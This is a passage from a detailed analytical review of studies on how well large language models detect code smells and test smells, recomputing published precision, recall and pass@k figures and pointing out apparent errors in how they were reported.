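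Twenty of the Large Class candidates were smelly, so recall for that smell, the share of smelly items that the detector flagged, must be a multiple of 1/20. Precision need not be, because its denominator is the number of items the detector flagged. In the paper's main results table, the Large Class figures labelled "precision" are 0.80, 0.50, 0.95, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.60, all multiples of 1/20, but those labelled "recall" include 0.83, 0.61 and 0.92, which are not.

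All 54 values labelled "precision" in the table equal, after rounding, a whole number divided by the number of smelly items for that smell, as recall would. The precision and recall labels therefore appear to be swapped. This doesn't affect the F1 scores, because F1 treats precision and recall alike.

This is a recomputation from rounded figures, but the samples are so small that only one set of counts fits each case below.

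| Detector and smell | Smelly items found | Clean items left unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, Data Class | 14 of 17 | 10 of 12 |
| Llama-3.3, Data Class | 16 of 17 | 9 of 12 |
| GPT-5 mini, Large Class | 10 of 20 | 8 of 10 |
| Llama-3.3, Large Class | 19 of 20 | 6 of 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Intensive Coupling | 15 of 19 | 8 of 11 |
| GPT-5 mini, Long Method | 20 of 25 | 4 of 5 |
| Llama-3.3, Long Method | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
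| DeepSeek-R1, Shotgun Surgery | 9 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| Llama-3.3, Feature Envy | 15 of 16 | 2 of 13 |
| Organic (a tool), Long Parameter List | 16 of 16 | 2 of 14 |

Correcting the labels reverses several of the paper's comments on individual detectors. GPT-5 mini, which the paper singles out for low precision on Large Class, was right in 10 of its 12 flags, and its weakness was that it missed half of the large classes. Llama-3.3 flagged 26 of the 29 Feature Envy candidates, and Organic flagged 28 of the 30 Long Parameter List candidates. The paper nevertheless credits Llama-3.3 with a precision of 0.94 and Organic with perfect precision on these smells, and suggests both detectors to teams that want to avoid "alert fatigue" from false positives. Teams that followed this advice would get more false alarms from these two detectors than from almost any other in the study.

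GPT-5 mini looks better on Long Method in the counts than in the comparison with the baseline. It found 20 of the 25 long methods and flagged one of the five clean ones, so it did tell the two groups apart, although five clean methods are too few to say how well. Llama-3.3 also found 20 long methods, but it flagged all five clean ones. The F1 scores, 0.87 for GPT-5 mini and 0.80 for Llama-3.3, reflect little of that difference.

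None of the models could tell smelly code from clean code on Feature Envy. Between 42% and 58% of each model's flags were correct, but 55% of the candidates were smelly, so picking candidates at random would have done about as well. For Refused Bequest, between 18% and 36% of each model's flags were correct, and a third of the candidates were smelly. DeepSeek-R1's flags were correct more often than chance on Shotgun Surgery and Dispersed Coupling, but it missed many of the smelly candidates.

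### Combining six detectors in a vote

Souza and colleagues also combined the four LLMs and two tools, counting a candidate as having a smell if at least three of the six detected it. This worked best for Large Class, where it found all 20 smelly classes with three false positives.

| Smell | F1 of the vote | Best single detector | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large Class | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
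| Data Class | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Long Method | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Dispersed Coupling | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Intensive Coupling | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Shotgun Surgery | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Long Parameter List | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Feature Envy | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Refused Bequest | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

According to the abstract, the vote outperforms the single detectors on five of the nine smells. It is clearly ahead on three of them, but on Data Class and Shotgun Surgery the scores differ only in the third decimal place.

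The paper also reports that the vote has the best recall on seven smells, but that count compares the vote's recall with the best single detector's precision, because the detector's precision and recall figures are swapped. After correction, the vote has higher recall than the best single detector on four smells (Data Class, Large Class, Intensive Coupling and Long Method) and the same recall on Dispersed Coupling. The advice to use the vote when the main concern is to avoid missing smells therefore holds for about half of the smells.

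The vote's scores are probably somewhat too high as well. The researchers chose three votes because, among the numbers they tried, three agreed best with the students' labels, and then measured the vote against those same labels. A fair test would need new candidates that weren't used to choose the number of votes.

Voting corrects errors only when the detectors make different ones. For Feature Envy, the two tools flagged 26 and 22 of the 29 candidates, Llama-3.3 flagged 26, and Qwen2.5-Coder flagged 19. As a result, 24 candidates received the three votes needed to be flagged, and half of those flags were wrong.

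The claim that LLMs beat static analysis tools on some smells mostly holds up. The best LLM had a higher F1 than the better tool on five smells: Data Class, Large Class, Intensive Coupling, Long Method and Feature Envy. The comparison slightly favours the LLMs because it takes the best of four models but the better of only two tools. The Feature Envy result comes from a model that flagged nearly everything, and on Long Method, GPT-5 mini found two more smelly methods than Organic but raised one false alarm. An LLM was clearly better only on Data Class, Large Class and Intensive Coupling.

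No single detector is best for every smell, although the exact ranking is unreliable. For example, Llama-3.3 scored 0.88 on Large Class and Qwen2.5-Coder scored 0.85, but Llama-3.3 made only two more correct flags and one more false alarm.

### Results on other Java and Python code

Ghadimi, Şahin and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Java Code Smell Detection*, used a much larger sample of 1,000 Java snippets from MLCQ, labelled by professional developers. They tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each model had to give every snippet a single label, either "clean" or one of four smells (Data Class, Feature Envy, Long Method and God Class).

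Llama-3.3 did best at telling smelly snippets from clean ones, with an accuracy of 70.7% and an F1 of 0.764. These figures imply about 474 correct flags and 293 errors per 1,000 snippets. The paper describes the dataset as balanced. If that means half of the snippets were smelly, Llama-3.3 found about 95% of the smelly snippets but also flagged about 53% of the clean ones. At those rates, only about one flag in six would be correct in a project where one snippet in ten is smelly.

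Ghadimi and colleagues attribute Llama-3.3's lead mainly to its high recall. Llama-3.3 showed the same tendency in the study by Souza and colleagues, flagging 25 of 30 Long Method candidates and 26 of 30 Long Parameter List candidates. A model that flags code this often will do well in F1 comparisons whenever at least half of the sample is smelly, but it may be a poor choice for scanning a whole project.

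Choosing the right label out of five was harder. The best model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B, was right 58.0% of the time. GPT-4o was 1.8 percentage points behind, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.14). Results differed sharply by smell. The best model recognised 92.6% of the Long Method snippets, while accuracy ranged from 6.1% to 42.6% for Feature Envy and from 2.0% to 38.9% for God Class.

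The God Class result is very different from the F1 of 0.88 for Large Class in the smaller study, although the two names describe nearly the same smell. But the tasks also differed. Souza and colleagues asked about one smell at a time and listed its symptoms, whereas a model that must pick one of five labels has to choose between God Class and Data Class even if a class seems to have both problems. The reference labels may also be harder to reproduce. The conventional models that Madeyski and Lewowski trained on MLCQ also did best on Long Method, much less well on Blob and worst on Feature Envy.

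*Attentionsmelling* (Gomes, Sousa and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on about 80 examples from a single Java project. Teams of students had labelled the examples, partly with the tool JDeodorant, and the researchers used the majority label. They ran the test four times, first with only the names of the smells in the prompt, then with definitions, then with dozens of code metrics added, and finally with different settings for randomness and repetition. They report that overall F1 rose from 0.50 to 0.78.

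The published scores again make it possible to work out the counts, which differ by one or two from the sample sizes given in the text. For Feature Envy, 20 of 28 methods were smelly:

| Version | Smelly methods flagged (of 20) | Clean methods flagged (of 8) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Definitions | 7 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Definitions and metrics | 18 | 7 | 0.68 |
| New settings as well | 19 | 7 | 0.71 |

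Across the prompt versions, GPT-4o went from flagging no methods to flagging almost all of them, although the prompts with definitions included an instruction to be "quite strict and restrictive". Flagging all 28 methods would give the same accuracy as the final version, 0.71. GPT-4o separated smelly from clean methods best with the second version, when seven of its eight flags were correct, but its accuracy was much lower because it missed 13 smelly methods.

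GPT-4o found all 21 methods with the Long Method smell under every version of the prompt, but it also wrongly flagged some of the 23 clean methods. It flagged 17 without a definition in the prompt, 10 with one, and 13 when the metrics were added. Gomes and colleagues also report perfect scores for God Class, but that test had only nine classes, two of them clean.

Small models have the same problem in an extreme form. *A Multi-Approach Evaluation of Python Code Smell Detection* (Oliveira, Andrade and colleagues, September 2026) tested eight open models with at most 16 billion parameters on Python code labelled by 37 volunteers, using six prompts for each model and smell. Many combinations of model, prompt and smell produced the same verdict for every item. For example, CodeLlama 13B flagged every class as a Data Class under all six prompts, though only about 16% were. The best F1 scores were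 1.00 for Lazy Class (a class that does too little to justify its existence), 0.84 for Large Class, and between 0.55 and 0.70 for the other four smells.

Oliveira and colleagues conclude that conventional machine learning clearly outperformed the language models at detecting Long Method, with an F1 of 0.91 against 0.58, but the two scores do not seem to measure the same thing. The language models' scores look like the average of the F1 for smelly items and the F1 for clean items, because models that gave every item the same verdict have a recall of exactly 0.50. The 0.91 appears to be the F1 for smelly items alone. About 84% of the methods were smelly, so flagging every method would also give an F1 of 0.91.

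### Why some smells are easier than others

Across these studies, LLMs generally detect smells of size and simple structure better than smells that involve several classes. The clearest reason is that a model can identify a long method, or a class with nothing but fields, getters and setters, from that code alone, while part of the evidence for Refused Bequest and Shotgun Surgery is in other files. In the study by Souza and colleagues, the model received only one file.

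One example is a class from the build server Jenkins, `LineTransformationOutputStream`, which extends Java's standard `OutputStream`. The students and the static analysis tools labelled it a Refused Bequest, but none of the four LLMs did. The class provides the operations expected of an output stream, so the models' answer is at least defensible. Like the models, the students rated the code of individual classes, so their labels for this smell may rest on equally incomplete evidence.

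Rule-based detection has the same difficulty. One rule that Oliveira and colleagues used for Lazy Class depends on how many ancestors a class has. This number can't be determined from an isolated piece of code, so the rule was satisfied almost every time. The detector found every lazy class, but only 15% of its flags were correct.

Missing files do not explain every failure. Souza and colleagues count Long Parameter List among the subjective and context-dependent smells, but anyone can count the parameters in a single line of code. What the definition leaves open is how many are too many. Their example is a pair of methods in the library fastjson, one of which looks like this:

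```java
void visitFieldInsn(int opcode, String owner, String name, String desc);
```

The students and the tools flagged these four-parameter lists as too long, but none of the LLMs did. All four parameters were visible to the models, so the disagreement is about the cut-off. Feature Envy also has no agreed cut-off separating it from ordinary cooperation between classes, and it can be hard to judge from the method alone. The method's code shows most of its calls to other classes, but deciding whether it belongs in one of those classes may require reading them.

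Saad and colleagues tested whether models do better when the prompt contains all the necessary code. They studied cohesion and coupling, two properties that underlie many smells. Cohesion is how closely the parts of one class belong together, and coupling is how strongly different classes depend on each other. A Large Class usually has low cohesion, while Feature Envy and Shotgun Surgery are coupling problems.

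The researchers made their examples by altering code from 210 Java projects, so they knew the correct answers in advance. To lower cohesion, they added methods from one to nine unrelated classes to a class whose own methods belonged together. To create coupling, they took a class that received a helper object from outside and made it depend directly on one specific kind of helper. They surrounded the altered classes with unrelated ones as noise. In the coupling examples, they removed most method bodies so that no other dependencies could make the answer uncertain.

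The researchers tested three versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters, and two small commercial models, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on three tasks of increasing difficulty. In the first, the models confirmed or rejected a stated relationship, such as whether two named classes were tightly coupled. In the second, they received one class or method and had to find everything that belonged with it. In the third, they had to find all the coupled pairs, or all the groups of related methods, without hints.

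On the first task, noise had little effect on judgements of cohesion. The largest DeepSeek-R1 had an F1 of 0.825 with methods from one unrelated class and 0.827 with methods from nine. For coupling, GPT-5 Nano's F1 fell from 0.96 at the lowest noise level to 0.79 at the highest, and the scores of the three DeepSeek-R1 models fell to between 0.50 and 0.57. Saad and colleagues conclude that reasoning about coupling is much more fragile than reasoning about cohesion.

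Part of that fall occurred because adding unrelated classes as noise also reduced the share of pairs that were coupled, from about 90% to about 10%. Flagging every pair would have given an F1 of about 0.95 at the lowest noise level and 0.18 at the highest. GPT-5 Nano's 0.79 under heavy noise is therefore much better evidence of skill than its 0.96 under light noise. The largest DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.90 under light noise, which is lower than flagging every pair would have scored.

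A comparison with people on the same examples avoids this problem, because the share of coupled pairs is the same for both. Seven developers and researchers took part, and each combination of task and noise level had at most seven examples. The table shows the results for finding coupled pairs or groups of methods without a hint. The cohesion scores use the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for a random grouping and 1 for a perfect one.

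| Third task | People | Best model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling, low noise | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Coupling, high noise | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Cohesion, low noise | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| Cohesion, high noise | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.29 |

In these small samples, noise made coupling harder for people too, and the gap between people and the best model hardly changed. The models fell further behind people on cohesion.

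The reasoning that the DeepSeek-R1 models wrote before answering gives better evidence of a specific weakness. On the first two coupling tasks, more than 90% of the classes in the prompt typically appeared in this reasoning. On the third task, under the heaviest noise, the share fell to about 61% for the largest model, which left many classes out of its analysis. The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of classes, from 45 pairs for 10 classes to 1,225 for 50.

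When the question named the pairs of classes to check, the models didn't have to search for them. On the examples that people also judged, the best model scored 0.99 under heavy noise and people scored 0.997. A developer who wants an LLM to look for coupling problems is therefore likely to get better answers by listing the pairs to check, perhaps using a static analysis tool, than by submitting a large body of code and asking what is wrong with it.

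## How well language models detect test smells

Judging a test smell usually takes less context than judging a code smell. Assertion Roulette and Magic Number Test are visible within a single test, so missing files matter less than they do for Refused Bequest or Shotgun Surgery. Published detection rates for test smells are high, with several above 90%, but many come from samples in which every test had the smell. A scorer that always answered "yes" would get 100% on such a sample.

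In an early experiment from 2024, researchers gave three chatbots examples of 30 types of test smell, collected from the literature and written in seven programming languages. ChatGPT-4 identified 21 of the types, Gemini Advanced 17 and Mistral Large 15. These counts don't measure recall, which requires many tests of each type. A model may recognise a published example of an Eager Test and still miss most of the eager tests in a real project. The counts also exclude false alarms, so a model that reported every smell in every test would be credited with all 30 types.

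### Agreement with rule-based tools in Java and Python

*Evaluating LLM's Effectiveness in Detecting and Correcting Test Smells* (Santana, Santos Junior and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger set of real tests, drawn from 66 Java and 248 Python projects. The researchers tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, all now old. The prompt defined one smell and asked whether the code had it, yes or no. The reference labels came from tsDetect for Java and, for Python, from PyNose, a similar tool with a reported precision of 94%. For each smell, the researchers sampled equal numbers of tests that the tool had and had not flagged.

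The abstract reports that Gemini had a "detection accuracy" of 80.32% in Java and 74.35% in Python. The labels came from tsDetect and PyNose, so these percentages measure agreement with those tools. They probably leave out the clean tests and make more sense as recall, the share of the tool's flags that the model repeated. Llama 3, for example, has a rate of 4.3% for one Python smell. If that were accuracy on a balanced sample, Llama 3 would have missed nearly all the smelly tests and flagged nearly all the clean ones, while a model that always answered "no" would score 50%.

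The table below shows the rates, in percent, for 11 of the 22 smells. A Sleepy Test pauses for a fixed time, and a test with Conditional Test Logic contains branches or loops. An Ignored Test is switched off, an Unknown Test has no assertions, and a Duplicate Assertion repeats an earlier one in the same test. Lack of Cohesion means the tests in one class are largely unrelated.

| Smell | Gemini, Java | GPT-4, Java | Llama 3, Java | Gemini, Python | GPT-4, Python | Llama 3, Python |
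|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleepy Test | 96 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Assertion Roulette | 98 | 99 | 83 | 89 | 88 | 55 |
| Mystery Guest | 97 | 95 | 96 | – | – | – |
| Conditional Test Logic | 98 | 88 | 65 | 85 | 68 | 24 |
| Resource Optimism | 89 | 87 | 89 | – | – | – |
| Magic Number Test | 87 | 65 | 53 | 96 | 89 | 54 |
| Eager Test | 83 | 62 | 76 | – | – | – |
| Ignored Test | 61 | 56 | 54 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
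| Unknown Test | 58 | 52 | 25 | 33 | 29 | 22 |
| Duplicate Assertion | 40 | 36 | 48 | 59 | 28 | 14 |
| Lack of Cohesion | – | – | – | 31 | 14 | 4 |

All three models did well on Sleepy Test and Mystery Guest, which a single statement, such as a pause or a file access, can reveal. They did worst on Lack of Cohesion, where detection requires comparing all the tests in a class. They also missed many cases of Duplicate Assertion, which requires comparing only the lines within one test.

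The low rates for Ignored Test and Unknown Test are harder to explain, because both smells are simple. Java programmers switch a test off with an explicit marker, and all three models found every ignored test in Python. The three models missed about the same share of the Java cases, so the cause may be a difference between tsDetect's rule and the definition or code in the prompt. Some Unknown Test labels may be wrong, because a tool may not recognise a check made through a helper method.

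The headline percentages also depend on how the smells are weighted. Gemini's 74.35% is the plain average of its rates for 17 Python smells, so a smell with very few examples counts as much as a common one. Its average for the 18 Java smells, calculated the same way, is 82.0%, not the 80.32% given in the abstract. For Obscure In-Line Setup, where a test contains too much preparation, the three models' rates are consistent with 16, 15 and 14 correct answers out of 17. Llama 3, which scored best on that smell, therefore probably beat Gemini by one test.

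Santana and colleagues report that detection rates for the smells common to Java and Python were generally higher in Java. The difference is small for Gemini, which averages 79.5% in Java and 78.2% in Python over the 13 smells with results in both languages. Its overall detection rate is lower in Python mostly because the researchers tested some hard smells, including Lack of Cohesion, only in that language.

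The only information about clean tests comes from an earlier stage of the study, which compared ten prompts. The most accurate Java prompt had a precision and recall of 0.77 and an accuracy of 0.78. These figures imply that about 46% of the tests were smelly and that the prompt left about 80% of the clean ones unflagged. The same calculation puts that share between 82% and 93% for the other nine prompts. These are rough estimates, because the published figures seem to be averages over several smells.

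If one in ten of a project's tests had the smell, a scorer with 80% specificity and 77% recall would be correct for only about 30% of the tests it flagged.

The researchers also asked the models to remove the smells. Their changes sometimes introduced new smells and often left the tests covering less code.

### Do the models find the smells that matter?

*Exploring Test Smells Across Programming Languages* (Silva, Bezerra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 117 papers for evidence of how serious each test smell is, both in developers' opinions and in its effect on maintenance. The most serious were Sleepy Test, Ignored Test, Resource Optimism and Mystery Guest, although Assertion Roulette and Eager Test are the most studied.

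The models agreed with at least 87% of tsDetect's flags for each of these four smells except Ignored Test. This is encouraging for Sleepy Test, since a fixed pause is easy to verify. It means much less for Resource Optimism, because only a third of tsDetect's flags for that smell were correct in the small sample that Panichella and colleagues labelled by hand. If tsDetect is wrong as often on other projects, a model that agrees with 89% of its flags is mostly agreeing with incorrect ones.

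### Pass@k and why it suits yes/no verdicts badly

Researchers have also tried much smaller models, which a team can run on its own computers. A 2025 experiment tested four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 150 smelly tests from real Java projects, 30 for each of five smells. Each model worked alone or as two or four "agents", which are separately prompted copies that share the work. With four agents, Phi-4, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 each reached a pass@5 of 96% for detection. Phi-4 was best at removing the smells, with a pass@5 of 75%.

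Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k tries is right. It comes from research on code generation, where it makes good sense: a programmer can run five candidate programs against a set of tests and keep one that passes. If each try is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Random guessing on a yes/no question has a 75% chance of being right at least once in two tries (1 − 0.5²) and a 97% chance in five (1 − 0.5⁵). It would be expected to do slightly better than the three models, whose pass@5 was 96%. The models were not necessarily guessing, because a scorer that is right on every first try also has a high pass@5. But if each try is a yes/no verdict, a pass@5 of 96% cannot distinguish a good scorer from random guessing.

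Smell detection also lacks the check that makes pass@k useful for code generation, where running tests can identify a correct sample. If five runs return three "yes" verdicts and two "no" verdicts, at least one verdict is right, but the team can't tell which. It could flag a test whenever any run returns "yes". The share of smelly tests flagged would then equal pass@k, but the share of clean tests wrongly flagged would grow with the number of runs by the same formula.

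Suppose a scorer flags 83% of smelly tests and 20% of clean ones on a single try, that its tries are independent, and that one test in ten is smelly:

| Tries | Smelly tests flagged | Clean tests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 20% | 0.32 |
| 2 | 97% | 36% | 0.23 |
| 5 | over 99% | 67% | 0.14 |

Pass@k on smelly tests rises from 83% to nearly 100%, while the scorer becomes less useful. The agent experiment had no clean tests in its sample of 150, so its results cannot show whether something similar happened there.

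The tests in that sample were also short, with at most 30 lines of code. On 30 longer tests, the four-agent version of Phi-4 detected 89% of the smells.

### Small models on manual tests

In a manual test, a person follows written instructions and checks what happens. These instructions can also have smells. For example, "Select a keyboard layout and click Continue" leaves the tester to guess which layout to choose.

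In *Investigating the Performance of Small Language Models in Detecting Test Smells*, Lucas, Palomba and colleagues (2025) tested three small models, Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (3 billion) and Phi-4 (14 billion), on 261 sentences from 143 manual tests for the operating system Ubuntu. Other researchers had already labelled each sentence with one of seven smells. The models received one sentence at a time, with the definition of its labelled smell, and had to decide whether the sentence had that smell.

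| Smell | Definition | Sentences | Gemma 3 | Llama 3.2 | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous Test | The wording allows different readings | 90 | 73% | 77% | 93% |
| Eager Action | One step contains several actions | 69 | 97% | 68% | 86% |
| Unverified Action | An action has no check | 64 | 39% | 69% | 77% |
| Misplaced Verification | A check is in the list of actions | 16 | 69% | 75% | 69% |
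| Conditional Test | A step depends on a condition | 9 | 56% | 100% | 78% |
| Misplaced Action | An action is in the list of checks | 8 | 68% | 63% | 63% |
| Misplaced Precondition | A requirement for starting the test appears as a step | 5 | 100% | 100% | 20% |

(Gemma 3's 68% for Misplaced Action must be a misprint, because no whole number out of eight gives it.)

The paper's main result is a pass@2 of 97% for Phi-4 and about 91% for both Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2. On single tries across 11 temperature settings, Phi-4 detected only 77% to 81% of the sentences, Gemma 3 49% to 54%, and Llama 3.2 45% to 53%. Random guessing would have scored about 50%. That comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because Lucas and colleagues counted a reply as correct only if its explanation matched the label, though some of Gemma 3's replies were just "yes" or "no".

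The pass@2 figures are also higher than the single-try results imply. If Gemma 3 detects at most 54% of the sentences on one try, two independent tries would detect at most 79%. The formula gives 91% only if the single-try rate is about 70%, which is roughly Gemma 3's overall rate in the table above. That overall rate is well above its result at any single temperature, so it probably combines several runs. If so, the pass@2 calculation counted the benefit of repeated tries twice.

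Phi-4's 97% also follows from the formula, with a starting rate of 83% (216 of 261 sentences). The formula assumes that a second try is independent of the first, but the paper reports that Phi-4 was 90% consistent over repeated submissions. A model that tends to repeat its answers will also repeat many of its misses, so a second try would correct fewer of them than the formula predicts.

Every sentence in the sample had the smell that the prompt asked about, so a model that always answered "yes" would have given 261 correct verdicts on the first try. The results don't include a false-alarm rate, so they can't rule out a bias toward "yes".

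The results for Misplaced Precondition show how this can favour the wrong model. The definition given to the models covers a precondition placed as the first action of a test, but the models saw only the sentence, not its position. Phi-4 replied to "Make sure auto-hide is enabled" that it could not be sure without more context, and this reasonable answer counted as a miss. Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 found all five cases, although their input did not show where the sentences stood.

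Misplaced Action has the same problem. "Open some windows" is a good instruction in a list of actions but a smell in a list of checks. Gemma 3 and Phi-4 treated it as a simple action. Llama 3.2 flagged the smell, but its explanation referred to a list of checks that it had not been given.

Lucas and colleagues then asked Phi-4 to write better prompts for three of the smells, and tried them on 19 sentences that Phi-4 had missed. With the new prompts, it detected all 6 ambiguous sentences and all 11 eager actions, but neither of the 2 conditional ones. The researchers expect a large improvement if they apply the method to the whole dataset.

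That expectation needs to be tested on clean sentences. The new prompt for Eager Action instructed Phi-4 to look for signs of premature execution and missing setup, which have little to do with the actual smell, putting several actions in one step. But Phi-4 still reported the smell in all 11 sentences. On a sample without clean sentences, any change that makes a model report a smell more often will look like an improvement.

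### Gemini 3 Pro on whole test cases

Lucas, Gheyi and colleagues (2026) avoided several of these problems in a follow-up study, *An Empirical Study of Gemini 3 for Detecting Natural Language Test Smells*. They gave a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro complete test cases in which each step was marked as an action or a check. The model had to list all the smells in each step, and could answer that a step had none. They tested it in January and February 2026 on 100 Ubuntu test cases with 2,618 steps.

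One of the researchers labelled 103 steps from 15 test cases by hand, some of which had no smells. The team compared Gemini with ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, which received the same prompt, and with Manual Test Sensei, an older tool that looks for keywords and sentence patterns. The last column below counts the steps where a scorer found exactly the same smells as the researcher.

| Scorer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Exact matches (of 103) |
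|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 87 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 72 |
| Manual Test Sensei | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 63 |

Gemini's lead over ChatGPT is unlikely to be due to chance. Of the 21 steps where only one of the two models matched the label exactly, Gemini matched 18 and ChatGPT matched 3. If the models were equally good, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 500 samples. That calculation treats the steps as independent, although they come from only 15 test cases. The prompt may also have suited Gemini better, because Gemini wrote the final version after ChatGPT had improved an earlier one.

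The scores are high partly because the prompt was detailed. In it, a step counted as a Conditional Test if it contained words such as "if", "when" or "unless", and as an Ambiguous Test if it contained words such as "properly" or "as expected". The researcher labelled the steps using the same definitions, so close agreement mainly shows that Gemini can apply written rules much as the researcher did.

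Even with these rules, some of the labels are open to dispute. One test step is to run a network command and note an address, with a remark in brackets that it should not be "0.0.0.0". Gemini reported Eager Action and Misplaced Verification. The researcher also labelled the step an Unverified Action, so Gemini's answer counted as incomplete. But the prompt explicitly ruled out that label for any step containing a check or an expected outcome, and Gemini followed this rule by treating the remark in brackets as one.

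Lucas and colleagues take the opposite view of a similar step, which asks the tester to "verify that everything is right" and then select an option. Manual Test Sensei flagged it as an Unverified Action, but they object that the step already includes the check.

Ambiguity caused many of the other disagreements. The researcher and ChatGPT both labelled the step "After approximately 30 seconds, open the network manager" as ambiguous, but Gemini flagged no problem. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are subjective. Only one person labelled the steps, so the study can't show whether a second person would have agreed with the first more often than Gemini did.

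The article attributes part of Gemini's success to reading whole test cases, which lets a model consider how the steps relate. But the prompt mostly prevented this, with instructions to ignore the surrounding steps for every smell except Unverified Action, where Gemini could look for a check immediately after the action. A simpler explanation is that Gemini had information on whether each step was an action or a check, which the small models lacked when they judged "Open some windows".

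For the same reasons, the study cannot establish the claim in its abstract that Gemini outperforms the small models. The small models judged isolated sentences that all contained smells, using a different prompt, and the researchers did not rerun them on the 103 steps. Gemini is very probably better, but the study has no common measure for comparing them. Gemini's recall of 0.91 is lower than Phi-4's pass@2 of 97% but higher than Phi-4's success rate on a single try.

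Across all 100 test cases, Gemini flagged 1,533 of the 2,618 steps, or 59%, and reported 2,293 smells. It reported Eager Action in 94 of the test cases and Ambiguous Test in 92. If the precision of 0.92 held for all the reported smells, roughly 180 of them would be wrong. The true number could differ considerably, because the 103 labelled steps favoured the most common smells. The overall scores are also not enough to work out how often Gemini flagged a clean step, because the article does not report how many of the 103 steps were clean.

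## How the prompt and the supplied information change the verdict

A change to the prompt can make a model more likely to flag any code, or better at distinguishing smelly code from clean code. Either effect can raise F1. Balanced accuracy, the mean of recall and specificity, helps to tell these effects apart. It is 0.5 for a model that gives every item the same verdict and 1 for a perfect model.

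### Definitions and computed metrics

Gomes and colleagues gave GPT-4o four versions of a prompt, and their overall results seem to improve steadily across the versions. They report the area under the ROC curve, which equals balanced accuracy for yes/no verdicts and can be recalculated from the scores they published for each smell.

| Version | Smelly items flagged (of 48) | Clean items flagged (of 33) | Balanced accuracy | Published value |
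|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 26 | 18 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Definitions | 35 | 12 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Definitions and metrics | 46 | 20 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| New settings as well | 47 | 19 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

The published balanced accuracy values match what the calculation gives when the reference labels and the model's verdicts are swapped. In the final version, 47 of the 66 flags were correct and 14 of the 15 unflagged items were clean, and the mean of those two shares is 0.82. Calculated the usual way, balanced accuracy hardly changed after the second version, because with the metrics GPT-4o flagged 11 more smelly items but also 8 more clean ones.

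With the second prompt, the model flagged more smelly items and fewer clean ones. The definitions may not explain all of this improvement, because the first prompt listed several smell names and asked which of them the code had, while the second asked about a single smell and told the model to be strict.

Disputed labels account for some of the errors that remained. For the final version, Gomes and colleagues list 13 errors on items that student teams had classified more than once. In six of these, fewer than 70% of the classifications agreed. But GPT-4o also flagged three methods as too long even though student teams had classified each as clean at least 93% of the time.

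Oliveira and colleagues tested the effect of adding metrics to a plain prompt for Python code and call the results mixed. Across six models and six smells, the metrics raised the score in 18 of 36 combinations and lowered it in 16. The gains were mostly for smells of whole classes (Large Class, Lazy Class and Data Class), where the score rose in 12 of 18 combinations. It rose in only 6 of 18 for Long Method, Long Parameter List and unexplained numbers. Many of the changes were small.

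### Worked examples and step-by-step instructions

In the study by Oliveira and colleagues, adding a worked example to the prompt often stopped the model from judging at all. With one labelled example, 20 of the 36 combinations have exactly the scores that a model would get by flagging every item, compared with only two under the plain prompt. The weaker models may have copied the label in the example.

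DeepSeek-R1, with 14 billion parameters, was the only one of the six models that never fell into a constant answer when it had an example. Its results for Lazy Class show how much one model's verdicts can move. The published scores fit a test set of 50 classes, six of them lazy, and the following counts:

| Prompt | Lazy classes found (of 6) | Clean classes flagged (of 44) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2 | 10 |
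| Plain, with metrics | 4 | 8 |
| One example | 6 | 27 |
| One example, with metrics | 4 | 2 |
| Step by step | 2 | 0 |
| Step by step, with metrics | 6 | 0 |

The example alone made the model flag far too much, and the instruction to reason step by step made it flag sparingly. Only the last combination gave a perfect result, but there were just six lazy classes, so finding or missing one changes recall by 17 percentage points.

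In Oliveira and colleagues' results for Large Class, step-by-step prompts raised the score from 0.69 to 0.73 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.51 to 0.73 for the smaller CodeLlama, but lowered it from 0.65 to 0.52 for Mistral and from 0.76 to 0.46 for DeepSeek-Coder-V2. These figures don't support their conclusion that such prompts consistently help with smells that require an understanding of the code's structure. The researchers also recommend step-by-step prompts with metrics for Long Method, although the best score for that smell, 0.58, came from a prompt with one example and metrics.

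Smell prompts often include checklists of symptoms, but there is little evidence of what the checklists add. Souza and colleagues gave every model four questions per smell and did not test a prompt without them. Checklists that Phi-4 wrote for Lucas and colleagues recovered 17 of 19 missed smells in manual tests, but that check included no clean sentences, so it could not show whether the checklists also caused more false alarms.

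### Asking for an explanation or a fix

Many teams ask a scorer to explain each problem and suggest a repair. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) measured how such requests affect the verdict. They studied whether code meets its requirements rather than whether it has smells, which gave them firmer labels. For each of more than 700 programming tasks, they had one correct program and one with a bug.

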